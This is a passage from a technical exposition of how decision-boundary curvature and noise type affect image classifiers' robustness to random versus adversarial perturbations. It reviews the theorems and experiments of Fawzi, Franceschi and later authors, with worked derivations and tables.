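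The proof uses only the two balls that touch the boundary at x*. One could therefore replace κ, the worst case over the whole boundary, with 1/q(x*), the value at the nearest point. The theorem would then cover images near which the boundary is smooth, even if it bends sharply elsewhere. The balls at x* still have to be very large, so the condition also depends on the boundary's shape away from x*.

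### The size and sign of the effect

The theorem bounds the effect of curvature, but modeling the boundary as a parabola also gives the effect's typical size and sign. This derivation isn't in the 2016 paper, but it needs only the geometry of the proof.

Close to x*, any smooth boundary is nearly a parabola. At a sideways distance s from x*, it is about κs²/2 from its tangent plane, where κ is a signed curvature, positive if the boundary curves around the image and negative if it curves away. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention.

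A random direction is almost parallel to the tangent plane, so a step of length t moves the image sideways by almost t. By then the boundary has moved towards the image by κt²/2, and what is left to cover is r* − κt²/2 instead of r*. The label changes when

t·cos θ = r* − κt²/2.

If the correction is small, one can use the flat value t = r*/cos θ on the right-hand side. This gives

t ≈ (r*/cos θ) · (1 − κ·r*/(2cos²θ)).

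In a random m-dimensional subspace, cos²θ is about m/d. The flat prediction therefore changes by a relative amount of about

−κ·r*·d/(2m).

The factor d/m appears because the boundary's departure from flatness grows with the square of the distance travelled, and the perturbation travels √(d/m) times as far as r*. Curvature doesn't matter for an adversarial perturbation, which goes straight to x*. For a perturbation in 1% of the dimensions, the effect of curvature is multiplied by 100, and for a typical random line through a colour photograph, by more than 150,000. For the median random line, the relative change is about −1.1·κ·r*·d.

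If the boundary's curvature varies with direction, the κ in this formula is the curvature along the sideways direction of the step. A random direction has a small component along every principal direction, so its curvature is usually close to the mean curvature, unless a few strongly curved directions dominate. Paiton and colleagues found principal curvatures of both signs at every boundary point they measured, so positive and negative contributions partly cancel in the mean. They don't cancel in the inscribed-ball curvature, which a single strongly curved direction can make large.

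### Two spheres with the same κ

An example with d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, shows how the sign of the curvature matters. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let r* = 0.2. Distances of this order are realistic, since Paiton and colleagues report that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network dropped from 95% accuracy to 51% under adversarial perturbations of length 0.1, and to 2% at length 0.25. Let the boundary be a sphere of radius R = 100, so that κ = 0.01 and κ·r* = 0.002, with the image either just inside or just outside it. This example is not from the 2016 paper, and the numbers below come from solving the two circle equations in the proof.

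Suppose first that the image's own class fills the sphere. A step parallel to the tangent plane, which would never cross a flat boundary, leaves the sphere after √(2Rr* − r*²) = 6.3. This is the longest random-noise distance for any line through the image, because a line at any other angle leaves the sphere sooner in one of its two directions. The median distance over random lines is 5.2, compared with 16.4 for a flat boundary.

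Now suppose the other class fills the sphere and the image lies outside it. A random line meets the sphere only if its cosine with the normal has an absolute value of at least 0.063, which is 3.5 times the typical value of 1/√3,072 = 0.018. About 5 lines in 10,000 meet the sphere, and for the rest the random-noise distance is infinite.

The table extends the comparison to random subspaces and gives the median distance in each case.

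| m | Flat boundary | Image's class fills the sphere | Other class fills the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 5.2 | infinite |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.9 | infinite |
| 31 | 2.01 | 1.84 | 2.27 |
| 307 | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.639 |

At m = 10, about 27% of random subspaces meet the outside sphere. At m = 31, about 1% of all dimensions, the two spheres shift the distance by −8% and +13%, close to the ±10% that the parabola formula gives. At m = 307, both shifts are below 1%. For single lines, the parabola formula gives a change of several hundred percent, which is too large for the formula to apply.

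The contrast is just as large in the usual noise test, here with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 added to every pixel value. This noise has length about 11. The adversarial distance is 0.2 for all three boundaries, but the noise changes the label 16% of the time when the boundary is flat, 98% of the time when the image is inside the sphere, and about 2 times in 100,000 when the other class is inside the sphere.

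Inside the sphere, the random-noise distance also stops growing with the number of pixels d. It stays below √(2r*/κ) because the boundary curves around the image, so even a line nearly parallel to the tangent plane soon meets it. The random-noise distance can grow as √d only if the boundary does not close around the image within a distance of about √d·r*.

Both spheres have κ = 0.01, so Theorem 2 treats them the same. To cover both cases, its upper bound assumes that the other class fills a ball, and its lower bound assumes that the image's own class does. If we know which way the boundary curves, one of the bounds no longer needs a curvature condition. Suppose the region of the image's class is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The region then lies entirely on one side of the tangent plane at x*, and a perturbation that reaches the plane has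 already changed the label. The upper bound of Theorem 1 therefore holds for two classes no matter how strongly the boundary bends. If the other class's region is convex, the same reasoning shows that the lower bound of Theorem 1 holds.

The sign of the curvature at x* also affects how large it can be. Paiton and colleagues point out that a boundary can't curve around the image with a radius smaller than r*, since some other boundary point would then be closer than x*. A boundary that curves away has no such limit, because the other class may be a tiny ball next to the image.

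### How strict the condition is

Fawzi and colleagues don't say how small κ·r* has to be for particular image sizes. The third column below gives the largest values their formulas permit with δ = 0.05 and two classes. For comparison, the last column gives the κ·r* at which the parabola formula predicts a 10% change in the distance, taking the median line when m = 1.

| d | m | Largest κ·r* in Theorem 2 | κ·r* for a 10% change |
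|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | 6·10⁻⁸ | 3·10⁻⁵ |
| 3,072 | 31 | 0.0008 | 0.002 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 1.2·10⁻⁹ | 6·10⁻⁷ |
| 150,528 | 1,505 | 0.0018 | 0.002 |

The condition is reasonable for subspaces with 1% of the dimensions. For the colour photograph, it requires an inscribed ball with a radius of at least about 550 r*, which is only slightly stricter than requiring that curvature change the distance by less than 10%.

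For a single random line, the curvature condition nearly requires the boundary to be a plane. With d = 3,072 and r* = 0.2, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 3.3 million. The greatest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 pictures is 55, and over that distance a sphere of this radius deviates from its tangent plane by less than 0.0005. For 1,000 classes, d = 150,528 and a 90% guarantee, κ·r_k would have to be below 3·10⁻¹⁶.

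The limit on curvature is this strict mostly because ζ₂ is large, at 1,087 for m = 1 and δ = 0.05. The theorem has to cover lines almost parallel to the tangent plane, which travel much farther than the median line before reaching the boundary, so curvature affects them much more. The loose estimate of the shortest shadows also raises ζ₂, which would be 254 under the exact distribution. For the median line, a curvature about 500 times larger than the theorem permits would still change the distance by only about 10%.

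The condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary. The two spheres are another example. Their κ·r* of 0.002 fails the condition at m = 31, even though curvature shifts the median distance there by at most 13%, and does not satisfy it until m = 56. Fawzi and colleagues remark that less restrictive conditions are possible if one knows the form of the boundary in advance, such as a union of spheres.

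They conclude that random noise must be about √d times as long as the adversarial perturbation "provided the curvature of the decision boundary is sufficiently small", and these numbers indicate how small that is. For single random lines, the theorem covers only boundaries that are practically flat. For subspaces of a few hundred dimensions or more, it covers noticeably curved boundaries, and whether trained networks satisfy the condition has to be measured.

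## Tests of the √(d/m) prediction on trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule directly by measuring the semi-random distance on four trained networks and comparing it with √(d/m)·r*.

### The 2016 experiment

Two of the networks were LeNets, which are small, early convolutional networks, one trained on MNIST and the other on CIFAR-10. The other two, VGG-F and the 19-layer VGG-19, classify ImageNet photographs. For each network and subspace size, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 random images and drew a new random subspace for each. They then used their variant of DeepFool to search that subspace for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They divided the perturbation's length by √(d/m)·r* and averaged over the images. This average, β, is 1 if the prediction is exact.

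The table gives β with its standard deviation. The rows for a flat boundary are derived from the geometry of random subspaces, assuming two classes and an exact solver, and are not from the paper.

| | m/d = 1/100 | 1/64 | 1/36 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.00 |
| *Flat, d = 784* | 1.11 ± 0.32 | 1.07 ± 0.24 | 1.03 ± 0.16 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.00 |
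| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 |
| *Flat, d = 3,072* | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 1.02 ± 0.11 | 1.01 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 |
| *Flat, d = 150,528* | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.003 | 1.00 |

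Every measured value of β lies between 1.00 and 1.10. The column for m/d = 1 does not test the prediction, because the subspace is then the whole space. In the first column, the subspaces have only about 8 dimensions for MNIST, 31 for CIFAR-10 and 1,505 for ImageNet. Fawzi and colleagues describe β as surprisingly close to 1 and infer that the boundaries of these networks have limited curvature.

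### What an exactly flat boundary would give

A flat boundary doesn't give β = 1 in small subspaces. The semi-random distance is r* divided by the length of the normal's shadow, and the average of a reciprocal is larger than the reciprocal of the average, so the mean ratio is above 1. Its exact value is

√(m/d) · Γ((m−1)/2)·Γ(d/2) / (Γ(m/2)·Γ((d−1)/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The mean of the squared ratio is m(d−2)/(d(m−2)), and the two together give the standard deviation. For m = 8 and d = 784, the mean is 1.11 and the standard deviation is 0.32. For m = 1,505 and d = 150,528, they are 1.0005 and 0.018.

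In the smallest subspaces, the MNIST value of 1.05 is 0.06 below the value for a flat boundary, even though it is slightly above the prediction. The standard error of the mean over 1,000 images is about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The same shortfall appears at m/d = 1/64.

Competing classes could explain why the measured value for m = 8 is 1.05 rather than 1.11. The flat rows assume one competing class, but a digit has nine. In an 8-dimensional subspace, the distance to each boundary varies so much that the nearest boundary overall is often not the nearest within the subspace. A second flat boundary at the same distance r* in a perpendicular direction would lower the mean from 1.11 to about 0.94, so one somewhat farther away could produce 1.05. β would also be lower if the boundary curved around the image, which would shorten the distance within the subspace, or if the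 solver overestimated r*, which is in the denominator of β. The MNIST row isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

For MNIST, the spread is only slightly larger than for a flat boundary, so the random choice of subspace explains most of it. For VGG-F at m/d = 1/100, the measured spread is 0.06, while a flat boundary would give 0.018, so the choice of subspace accounts for about a tenth of the variance. For VGG-19 it accounts for about a twentieth. The rest must come from differences between images or from solver errors.

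### Does curvature explain the excess?

On ImageNet the subspaces are large enough that a flat boundary would give a ratio of almost exactly 1, so the 4% excess at m/d = 1/100 needs an explanation. A boundary that curves away from the image would lengthen the distance. The parabola formula for curved boundaries gives a relative change of −κ·r*·d/(2m), so a 4% excess corresponds to κ·r* ≈ −0.0008, a weak curvature with a radius of about 1,250 r*.

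The formula also predicts that the excess grows in proportion to d/m, so an excess of 4% at m/d = 1/100 implies one of 0.6% at 1/16. The measured excess at 1/16 is 2% for both VGG networks, and rounding can't explain the difference. Solving the formula for κ·r* with VGG-F's measurements gives about −0.0025 at 1/16 and −0.0008 at 1/100, although the network is the same.

On CIFAR-10, the LeNet's values exceed the flat values by 0.009, 0.016, 0.031, 0.044 and 0.075, from the largest subspaces to the smallest. If the excess were strictly proportional to d/m and fitted to the last value, it would be 0.003, 0.012, 0.027, 0.048 and 0.075. The published figures have only two decimals, and all but the first value agree within that rounding. Curvature away from the image, with κ·r* ≈ −0.0015, is therefore a reasonable explanation for the CIFAR-10 row but not for the ImageNet rows.

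The curvature account could still hold for ImageNet if the boundary bends near the closest point and flattens farther out. The parabola formula assumes that the bending continues unchanged, but the perturbations at m/d = 1/100 are 2.5 times as long as those at 1/16, so they could reach the flatter part.

The other possibility is that the solver overestimates the distance inside a subspace. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. If its first linear step lands beyond the boundary, it returns the length of that step even though a shorter one would have been enough. If the step falls short, it continues until it crosses the boundary. It would therefore detect boundaries farther away than the linear estimate but miss some nearer ones, so β could exceed 1 even if curvature of both signs balanced exactly. However, this bias would also grow roughly as d/m, so it can't explain the slow growth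 on ImageNet by itself. An error already present in fairly large subspaces would fit better, for example if the search takes several steps towards different classes and their sum is longer than the direct route.

The 2016 paper does not independently measure the solver's error. A simple check would be to bisect back along the perturbation the solver found, which removes any overshoot, and then repeat the search with a stronger optimiser. The excess is only a few percent, so a solver error of the same size could explain all of it.

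### Opposite curvatures can average out

Because β is an average, it limits only the average effect of curvature. If half of the images had a ratio of 0.98 and the other half 1.10, the mean would be 1.04 and the standard deviation 0.06, which are the figures for VGG-F at m/d = 1/100. The boundary would then curve around the images in the first group and away from those in the second. The published mean and standard deviation are also consistent with a network whose curvature is always slightly negative, measured with a noisy solver.

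Positive and negative curvatures also partly cancel within a single image, so a value near 1 is weak evidence about the inscribed-ball curvature κ on which Theorem 2 depends. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary instead of estimating κ.

### A message hidden in a photograph

Fawzi and colleagues also show what a perturbation from a small subspace can look like. They built the subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at random positions and scales in the image. It had about 660 dimensions, or d/228. The smallest perturbation in this subspace that changed a network's label for a photograph, from "potflower" to "pineapple", was a sum of these words at different intensities. The altered photograph is indistinguishable from the original by eye.

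If the subspace were truly random and the boundary flat, the perturbation would be √228 ≈ 15 times as long as r*. With a typical adversarial change of an eighth of a grey level per value, this would be about two grey levels, which is consistent with the perturbation being invisible. But only the positions and sizes of the words were random, and all the directions shared the shapes of the letters, so the subspace was not random in the sense of the theorem. The perturbation would be shorter than predicted if the boundary's normal contained a lot of such strokes and edges, and longer if it contained few. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge this departure in a footnote and take the example to suggest that the theory holds approximately for subspaces whose statistics are close to random. They do not give the length of the perturbation, so the demonstration can't confirm the factor of 15.

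### Single random lines and the pixel range

The table has no column for m = 1, the case of ordinary random noise. One good reason to omit it is that β is a mean, and the mean distance to the boundary along a random line is infinite. The omission still matters because curvature has its largest effect on single lines.

For ImageNet, d/m is 1,505 times larger at m = 1 than in the table's first column. If VGG-F's 4% excess came from a uniform curvature of κ·r* = −0.0008, a random line would reach the boundary only if its cosine with the normal were at least 0.04, about 15 times the typical value. Almost no line would, so random noise of any strength would leave the label unchanged unless it reached the region of another class. But noise in one random direction made VGG-F classify the photograph of the cauliflower as an artichoke. Either the excess has another cause or the curvature doesn't continue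 at that level over hundreds of r*. The agreement at m/d = 1/100 is therefore a poor guide to the random-noise distance.

Long random steps also push some pixel values out of the valid range. At the median flat-boundary distance, the values in an ImageNet picture typically change by about 74 grey levels, which pushes about 8% of mid-grey values and half of all black values out of range.

Clipping the values back into range changes the test. With noise of standard deviation σ, clipping makes black pixels 0.4σ brighter on average and white pixels 0.4σ darker. It therefore adds a loss of contrast that is the same for every draw of the noise. Because this loss is not random, it need not be almost parallel to the boundary, and it may move the image closer to the boundary or farther away.

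The semi-random perturbations for ImageNet avoid the problem, since even at m/d = 1/100 they change a value by little more than one grey level. But it does affect the table's MNIST row. DeepFool's adversarial perturbations for one MNIST network averaged 20% of the image's length, so at m/d = 1/100 a perturbation ten times as long would be twice as long as the image. Most pixels of a digit are black, and the perturbation would give about half of those pixels negative values, which a real image can't have. The MNIST row therefore describes the boundary in a region that contains few possible images.

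### Later tests

The closest later test is by Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They fixed the maximum perturbation length ε and counted how many images an attack could get mislabelled. The attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever its length exceeds ε. If the boundaries are flat, an attack confined to a random m-dimensional subspace succeeds on an image when √(d/m)·r* ≤ ε, or equivalently r* ≤ ε·√(m/d). The success rates for all subspace sizes should therefore fall on a single curve when plotted against ε·√(m/d).

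The results matched the √(d/m) prediction almost exactly for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ResNets are residual networks, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, and they are newer than the designs tested in 2016. The ImageNet test covered 10,000 images, with eight subspace sizes and eight values of ε. Unlike the attacks in the 2016 experiment, these kept the pixels within their valid range.

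Godfrey and colleagues, however, usually let the attack change only a random selection of pixel values. They used uniformly random subspaces only on MNIST, with similar results. For a flat boundary, the projection of the normal onto a random selection of pixel values also has an average squared length of m/d, but this squared length varies more if a few pixels account for most of the normal's length.

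The result supports the √(m/d) scaling over a wide range of subspaces, but it is less precise than β. Godfrey and colleagues judge the agreement from plots without measuring the remaining gap, and a shift of 4% would hardly be visible. They also found that some standard step sizes were too small for the perturbation to reach the permitted length. This flaw in the search method made the attack weaker than its nominal ε and distorted the measured distance, so they chose larger steps.

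Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, derived lower bounds on the share of images that perturbations within a given subspace can get mislabelled. The bounds assume that the gradient of the score is strong and changes slowly, and they depend on how well the subspace aligns with that gradient. The researchers compared the bounds with one-step gradient attacks on small networks, including one that separates the digits 0 and 8, and found them close to the actual rates. They also cite SimBA, an attack on ImageNet classifiers that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values, or 1.1% of the dimensions. That is close to the smallest subspaces in the 2016 table, but without the lengths of the perturbations, the success rate doesn't test the factor of 10.

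*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) varies d instead of m by comparing classifiers on the same kinds of images at several resolutions. On one dataset, the mean squared change per value needed to cause a wrong label fell by a factor of about 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The experiment tests how r* depends on image size, but the attacks were not confined to random subspaces.

A limited search of preprints from 2023 onwards found no repeat of the 2016 table for residual networks, vision transformers or adversarially trained networks. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and adversarially trained networks, which learn from adversarially perturbed images, may not have boundaries like those of a VGG network. Adversarial training also increases r*, and the curvature correction depends on the product κ·r*, so the same curvature would have a greater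 effect.

### An attack that relies on flat boundaries

Indirect evidence comes from an attack designed around low curvature. In *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), the attacker sees only the label a classifier assigns to each submitted image. The attack finds a point on the boundary by bisection and adds many random noise vectors to it, one at a time. If the boundary is flat there, a plane separates the vectors that change the label from those that leave it unchanged. The attack reverses the sign of the vectors that leave the label unchanged, then averages all the vectors. The components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, so the average points along the normal. The attack then moves from the original image along the estimated normal until it meets the boundary, and repeats the procedure from the new point.

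On 350 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, an attack that assumes a locally flat decision boundary found perturbations with a median ℓ2 length of 1.06 after 20,000 queries, compared with 1.85 for HopSkipJump, a leading attack at the time. After 1,000 queries, the medians were 11.76 for the flat-boundary attack and 14.56 for HopSkipJump. The comparison is weak evidence of flatness because HopSkipJump also estimates a gradient from queries.

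The attack's query schedule is a stronger test of whether the boundary is flat. On an exactly flat boundary, N queries give an estimated normal whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.8/√(0.64 + d/N). Using all 20,000 queries at a single boundary point would give a cosine of 0.28 and a perturbation of 3.6 r*. The published schedule spreads the queries over 14 rounds, with about 5,900 in the last, which would give a perturbation of 6.4 r*. A single round should therefore do best if the boundary is flat all the way from the starting point to the point nearest the image. Rahmati and colleagues found that a single round did worst of the three schedules they compared. They attribute this to the remaining curvature, which more queries in one round can't remove.

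The effect of noise strength also suggests that the boundary is nearly flat only over short distances. If the boundary were a plane through the starting point, the noisy copies would split evenly between the two sides at any noise strength. Rahmati and colleagues observed an even split only at intermediate strengths. With very strong noise, every copy received a different label from the original, so at that scale the region of the original class no longer resembles a half-space. The normal is therefore useful to the attack, but the attack has to keep re-estimating it.

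It is unclear how close the attack comes to the flat-boundary prediction. Rahmati and colleagues list a median perturbation length of 0.026 for DeepFool, which has full access to the network. By that measure, their own perturbations would be about 40 r* long instead of 6.4 r*. Curvature could explain the difference, but so could a mismatch of units. Moosavi Dezfooli's figures imply an r* of about 0.2 for ImageNet when pixel values run from 0 to 1, more than seven times the listed value.

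Curvature is a practical obstacle that later attacks try to overcome. *CGBA* (2023) reports that GeoDA is less effective where the boundary is sufficiently curved, and searches along a semicircle instead of straight along the normal. It also needs a separate variant for highly curved boundaries.

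## Sparse, quantisation and correlated noise

The √d law describes white noise, which is equally likely to point in every direction. Much of the noise in real images is not white. A faulty sensor can badly corrupt just a few pixels, rounding changes each value by a limited amount, and the grain in a photograph is often stronger in bright areas. Franceschi and colleagues worked out how the adversarial distance limits robustness to such noise, first for linear classifiers and then for nearly flat boundaries.

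### Noise scale at a fixed error rate

Let v be a random vector whose distribution ν determines the type of noise, and let the number α scale its strength. The noise scale r_{ν,ε}(x) is the smallest |α| at which the classifier labels x + αv differently from x with probability at least ε. If no such α exists, the scale is infinite.

The random-noise distance is measured along one line until the label changes, whereas the noise scale depends only on the labels at the end points, over all draws of v. The noise scale is therefore unaffected by a thin region of another class that lies between the input and the end points. For a flat boundary and noise symmetric about zero, the noise scale is usually finite when ε is below ½, while the mean distance along a random line is infinite.

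If v is white Gaussian noise with a mean squared length of 1, the half-space formula gives an exact noise scale of √d·r*/z, where z = −Φ⁻¹(ε). The experiments below use ε = 1.5% and ε = 15%, which give scales of 0.46·√d·r* and 0.96·√d·r*.

### Uniform noise from an ℓp ball

The ℓp length of a vector x is (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d|ᵖ)^(1/p). At p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute values, and as p grows to infinity it approaches the largest absolute value. The first family of noise is uniform over the ball of vectors with ℓp length at most 1.

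With p = ∞, every pixel value changes independently by an amount between −α and α, a standard model of rounding errors. With p = 1, a few values change a lot and most change little. Franceschi and colleagues use this to model salt-and-pepper noise, in which stray pixels turn black or white. The p = 1 noise is only loosely sparse, because in high dimensions the changes behave almost like independent draws from a double exponential distribution, so nearly every value changes a little. In a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the largest change is only about 12 times the average size.

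For a linear classifier with score f(x) = wᵀx + b, the adversarial distance in ℓp length is

‖r_p*‖_p = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_p′, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.

For p = ∞, the best attack shifts every value by the same amount in its harmful direction, so its effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights. For p = 1, the best attack puts the whole change into the value with the largest absolute weight.

Random noise changes the label when α·wᵀv is large enough to cancel the score. Each entry of v has a typical size of about d^(−1/p) and a random sign, so wᵀv is typically about ‖w‖₂·d^(−1/p). The required scale is then about d^(1/p)·|f(x)|/‖w‖₂, and dividing by the adversarial distance gives

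d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖₂.

Theorem 1 of Franceschi and colleagues confirms this estimate. For small enough ε, the ratio of the noise scale to the adversarial distance lies between ζ₁(ε) and ζ₂(ε) times this factor. Here ζ₁ = C√ε and ζ₂ = 1/√(c − √(c′ε)) for universal constants C, c and c′, so they depend only on ε and differ from the constants in the random-subspace theorems. The lower bound comes from Markov's inequality applied to (wᵀv)². The upper bound uses the Paley–Zygmund inequality, by which a non-negative random variable whose variance is not too large relative to its squared mean exceeds a given fraction of its mean with at least a certain probability.

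With L classes, the lower bound uses ε/(L − 1) instead of ε. For ImageNet, this makes C√ε about 32 times smaller. For p above 1, a better lower bound, proportional to 1/√ln(3/ε), shrinks by a factor of only about 1.5. Franceschi and colleagues found in their experiments that the two-class constant still gave a valid lower bound.

The table gives the factor for a colour photograph with d = 150,528 and three kinds of weight vector.

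| Noise | All weights equally large | Random weight vector | Only one pixel value matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 388 | about 1,900 | 150,528 |
| ℓ2 | 388 | 388 | 388 |
| ℓ∞ | 388 | 310 | 1 |

For p = 2, the factor is √d for any weights, because Euclidean length doesn't depend on the choice of axes. For other values of p, the factor depends on how the weights are spread over the pixels. If the classifier depends on a single pixel value, it is barely more robust to random ℓ∞ noise than to an adversary, because an adversary who may change every value by at most α gains nothing from changing the others. At ε = 1.5%, the noise scale is then 1.03 times the adversarial distance.

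The middle column follows from Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper. For a weight vector that points in a uniformly random direction, the factor for p above 1 approaches

√d · √2 · (Γ((2p−1)/(2(p−1)))/√π)^(1−1/p),

and for p = 1 it approaches √(2d·ln d).

The weights affect the table through the adversarial distance in the denominator and hardly affect the noise itself. When many pixel values contribute, wᵀv is a sum of many small terms and is close to normal. For a flat boundary, the error rate then depends on the noise only through σ, its standard deviation in each value. The rate is Φ(−r*/σ) for sparse and rounding noise too, where r* is the ordinary ℓ2 distance. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) extends the Gaussian formula for linear classifiers to any noise that is independent across values. The result holds as d grows and requires Lyapunov's condition,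 which prevents a few terms from dominating the sum. The classifier that reads one pixel value violates this condition.

### Gaussian noise with any covariance

Noise in neighbouring pixels is often correlated. A covariance matrix Σ lists the variance of each value and how each pair of values varies together. Franceschi and colleagues scale Σ so that its diagonal adds up to 1, which makes α the root mean square length of the noise.

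For a linear classifier, α·wᵀv is a normal variable with standard deviation α·‖√Σ w‖₂. The noise scale is therefore exactly

r_{Σ,ε} = (r*/z) · ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂.

Their Theorem 2 gives lower and upper bounds of √(1/(2 ln(1/ε))) and √(1/(1 − √(3ε))) in place of the exact constant 1/z, for ε below 1/3. At ε = 1.5%, the bounds are 0.35 and 1.13, and 1/z is 0.46.

The square of ‖√Σ w‖₂/‖w‖₂ is the variance of the noise along the boundary's normal. White noise has variance 1/d in every direction, which gives the factor √d. For other noise, the variance along the normal is an average of the variances along the noise's principal directions, weighted by the squared components of the normal in those directions. If the normal points in a random direction, this average is about 1/d for any Σ that spreads the noise over many directions. For noise that is equally strong in all its directions, the proof that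 the factor stays close to √d requires at least about 140 of them.

If the noise favours the normal, the gain disappears. Suppose a share a of the noise's mean squared length lies along the normal n, and the rest is spread evenly over the other d − 1 directions. Then

Σ = a·nnᵀ + ((1 − a)/(d − 1))·(I − nnᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix. The variance along n is a, so the factor is 1/√a. The last column of the table applies this to an ImageNet photograph with r* = 50 on the 0–255 scale. It gives the root mean square change per value at which the label changes in 16% of draws.

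| Share of the noise along the normal | Factor | Change per value (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/150,528 (white noise) | 388 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 4 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.13 |

If 1% of the noise's energy lies along the normal to the boundary, the factor falls from 388 to 10, although the other 99% has no effect on the label. Noise with no component along the normal can never change the label if the boundary is flat. If the boundary is curved, noise confined to its most curved directions can also be unusually damaging.

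The normal to a trained network's decision boundary aligns more with some natural kinds of noise than with others. *AugMix* (2019) reports a test that adds a single Fourier pattern, a wave of one frequency and orientation, to every CIFAR-10 test image. A standard network withstood low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80% on high-frequency ones. If the boundaries are close to flat, this means their normals have larger components at high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that white noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated in the low ones. Training with Gaussian noise made networks more robust to high-frequency perturbations and less robust to low-frequency ones. Robustness to white noise is therefore a poor guide to robustness against fog, even for a flat boundary.

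### Locally approximately flat boundaries

To extend these results to neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues assume that the boundary is locally approximately flat (LAF). Let x* be the boundary point nearest the image x, and take two planes parallel to the tangent plane at x*. The near plane lies a fraction γ of the way from x* to x, and the far plane lies equally far beyond x*. The classifier is (γ, η)-LAF at x if, within distance η of x, every point on x's side of the near plane has the same label as x and every point beyond the far plane has a different label. The boundary may take any shape between the planes. If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat within distance η of x, and if η is also infinite, it is a plane.

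Theorem 3 uses the linear factor with the gradient of the score at x* in place of w:

F = d^(1/p) · ‖∇f(x*)‖_p′ / ‖∇f(x*)‖₂.

If the classifier is (γ, η)-LAF at x and η ≥ (1 + γ)·ζ₂(ε)·F·‖r_p*‖_p, then

(1 − γ)·ζ₁(ε)·F ≤ r_{p,ε}(x)/‖r_p*‖_p ≤ (1 + γ)·ζ₂(ε)·F.

The proof treats each plane, at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the adversarial distance, as the boundary of a linear classifier. Noise that falls short of the near plane can't change the label, and noise that passes the far plane must change it, so the noise scale lies between the noise scales of the two linear classifiers. Theorem 4 applies the same argument to Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so the theorem allows a small probability, ε/2, for draws that fall outside the radius η.

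LAF applies only to the region around one image, unlike the inscribed-ball curvature κ of Fawzi and colleagues. It also doesn't require a smooth boundary, because any plane through x* can replace the tangent plane. A ReLU network, for which κ is infinite, can still be LAF if the creases in its decision boundary stay between the two planes.

The "local" region in this condition is large, though. Its radius η has to be at least as long as the noise, which is about √d·r* for ℓ2 noise, and the boundary must stay within γ·r* of the tangent plane out to that distance. A boundary of constant curvature κ departs from the plane by about κη²/2, so κ·r* can be at most about 2γ/d. For the colour photograph and γ = 0.1, that limit is 1.3·10⁻⁶. It is still about 1,000 times higher than the limit in the 2016 theorem for a single random line with δ = 0.05, because a noise scale at a fixed ε doesn't depend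 on the few lines that run almost parallel to the boundary.

Franceschi and colleagues add that the results still hold if the LAF condition is met only with high probability. If it fails for a fraction ρ of the noisy images, the error rate changes by at most ρ, so the bounds hold with ε shifted by ρ. At ε = 1.5%, the failures must stay well below 1.5% of the draws. A boundary that bends strongly in one direction could meet this requirement even with a large κ, since random noise has only a tiny component in any single direction.

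### Tests on MNIST and ImageNet

The first experiment used a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and is right on 84% of MNIST test images. For each p, Franceschi and colleagues took 1,000 random test images and searched for the smallest ℓp ball in which 1.5% of the points had a different label. They compared this radius with the estimate

ζ₀·√d·(Γ((2p−1)/(2(p−1)))/√π)^(1−1/p)·‖r_p*‖_p,

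where ζ₀ ≈ 0.72 is fitted to the data. The estimate followed the measured radius closely over the whole range of p, and the radius stayed between the theoretical bounds.

They then kept ζ₀ = 0.72 and repeated the test with VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet validation images, using DeepFool to approximate the adversarial distance. The estimate was again close for every p they tried. This is better evidence than the MNIST result because they did not refit the constant. But the vertical axis of their plot spans eight orders of magnitude, and most of the variation along the curve comes from the unit of length, d^(1/p), so the plot can't reveal moderate errors.

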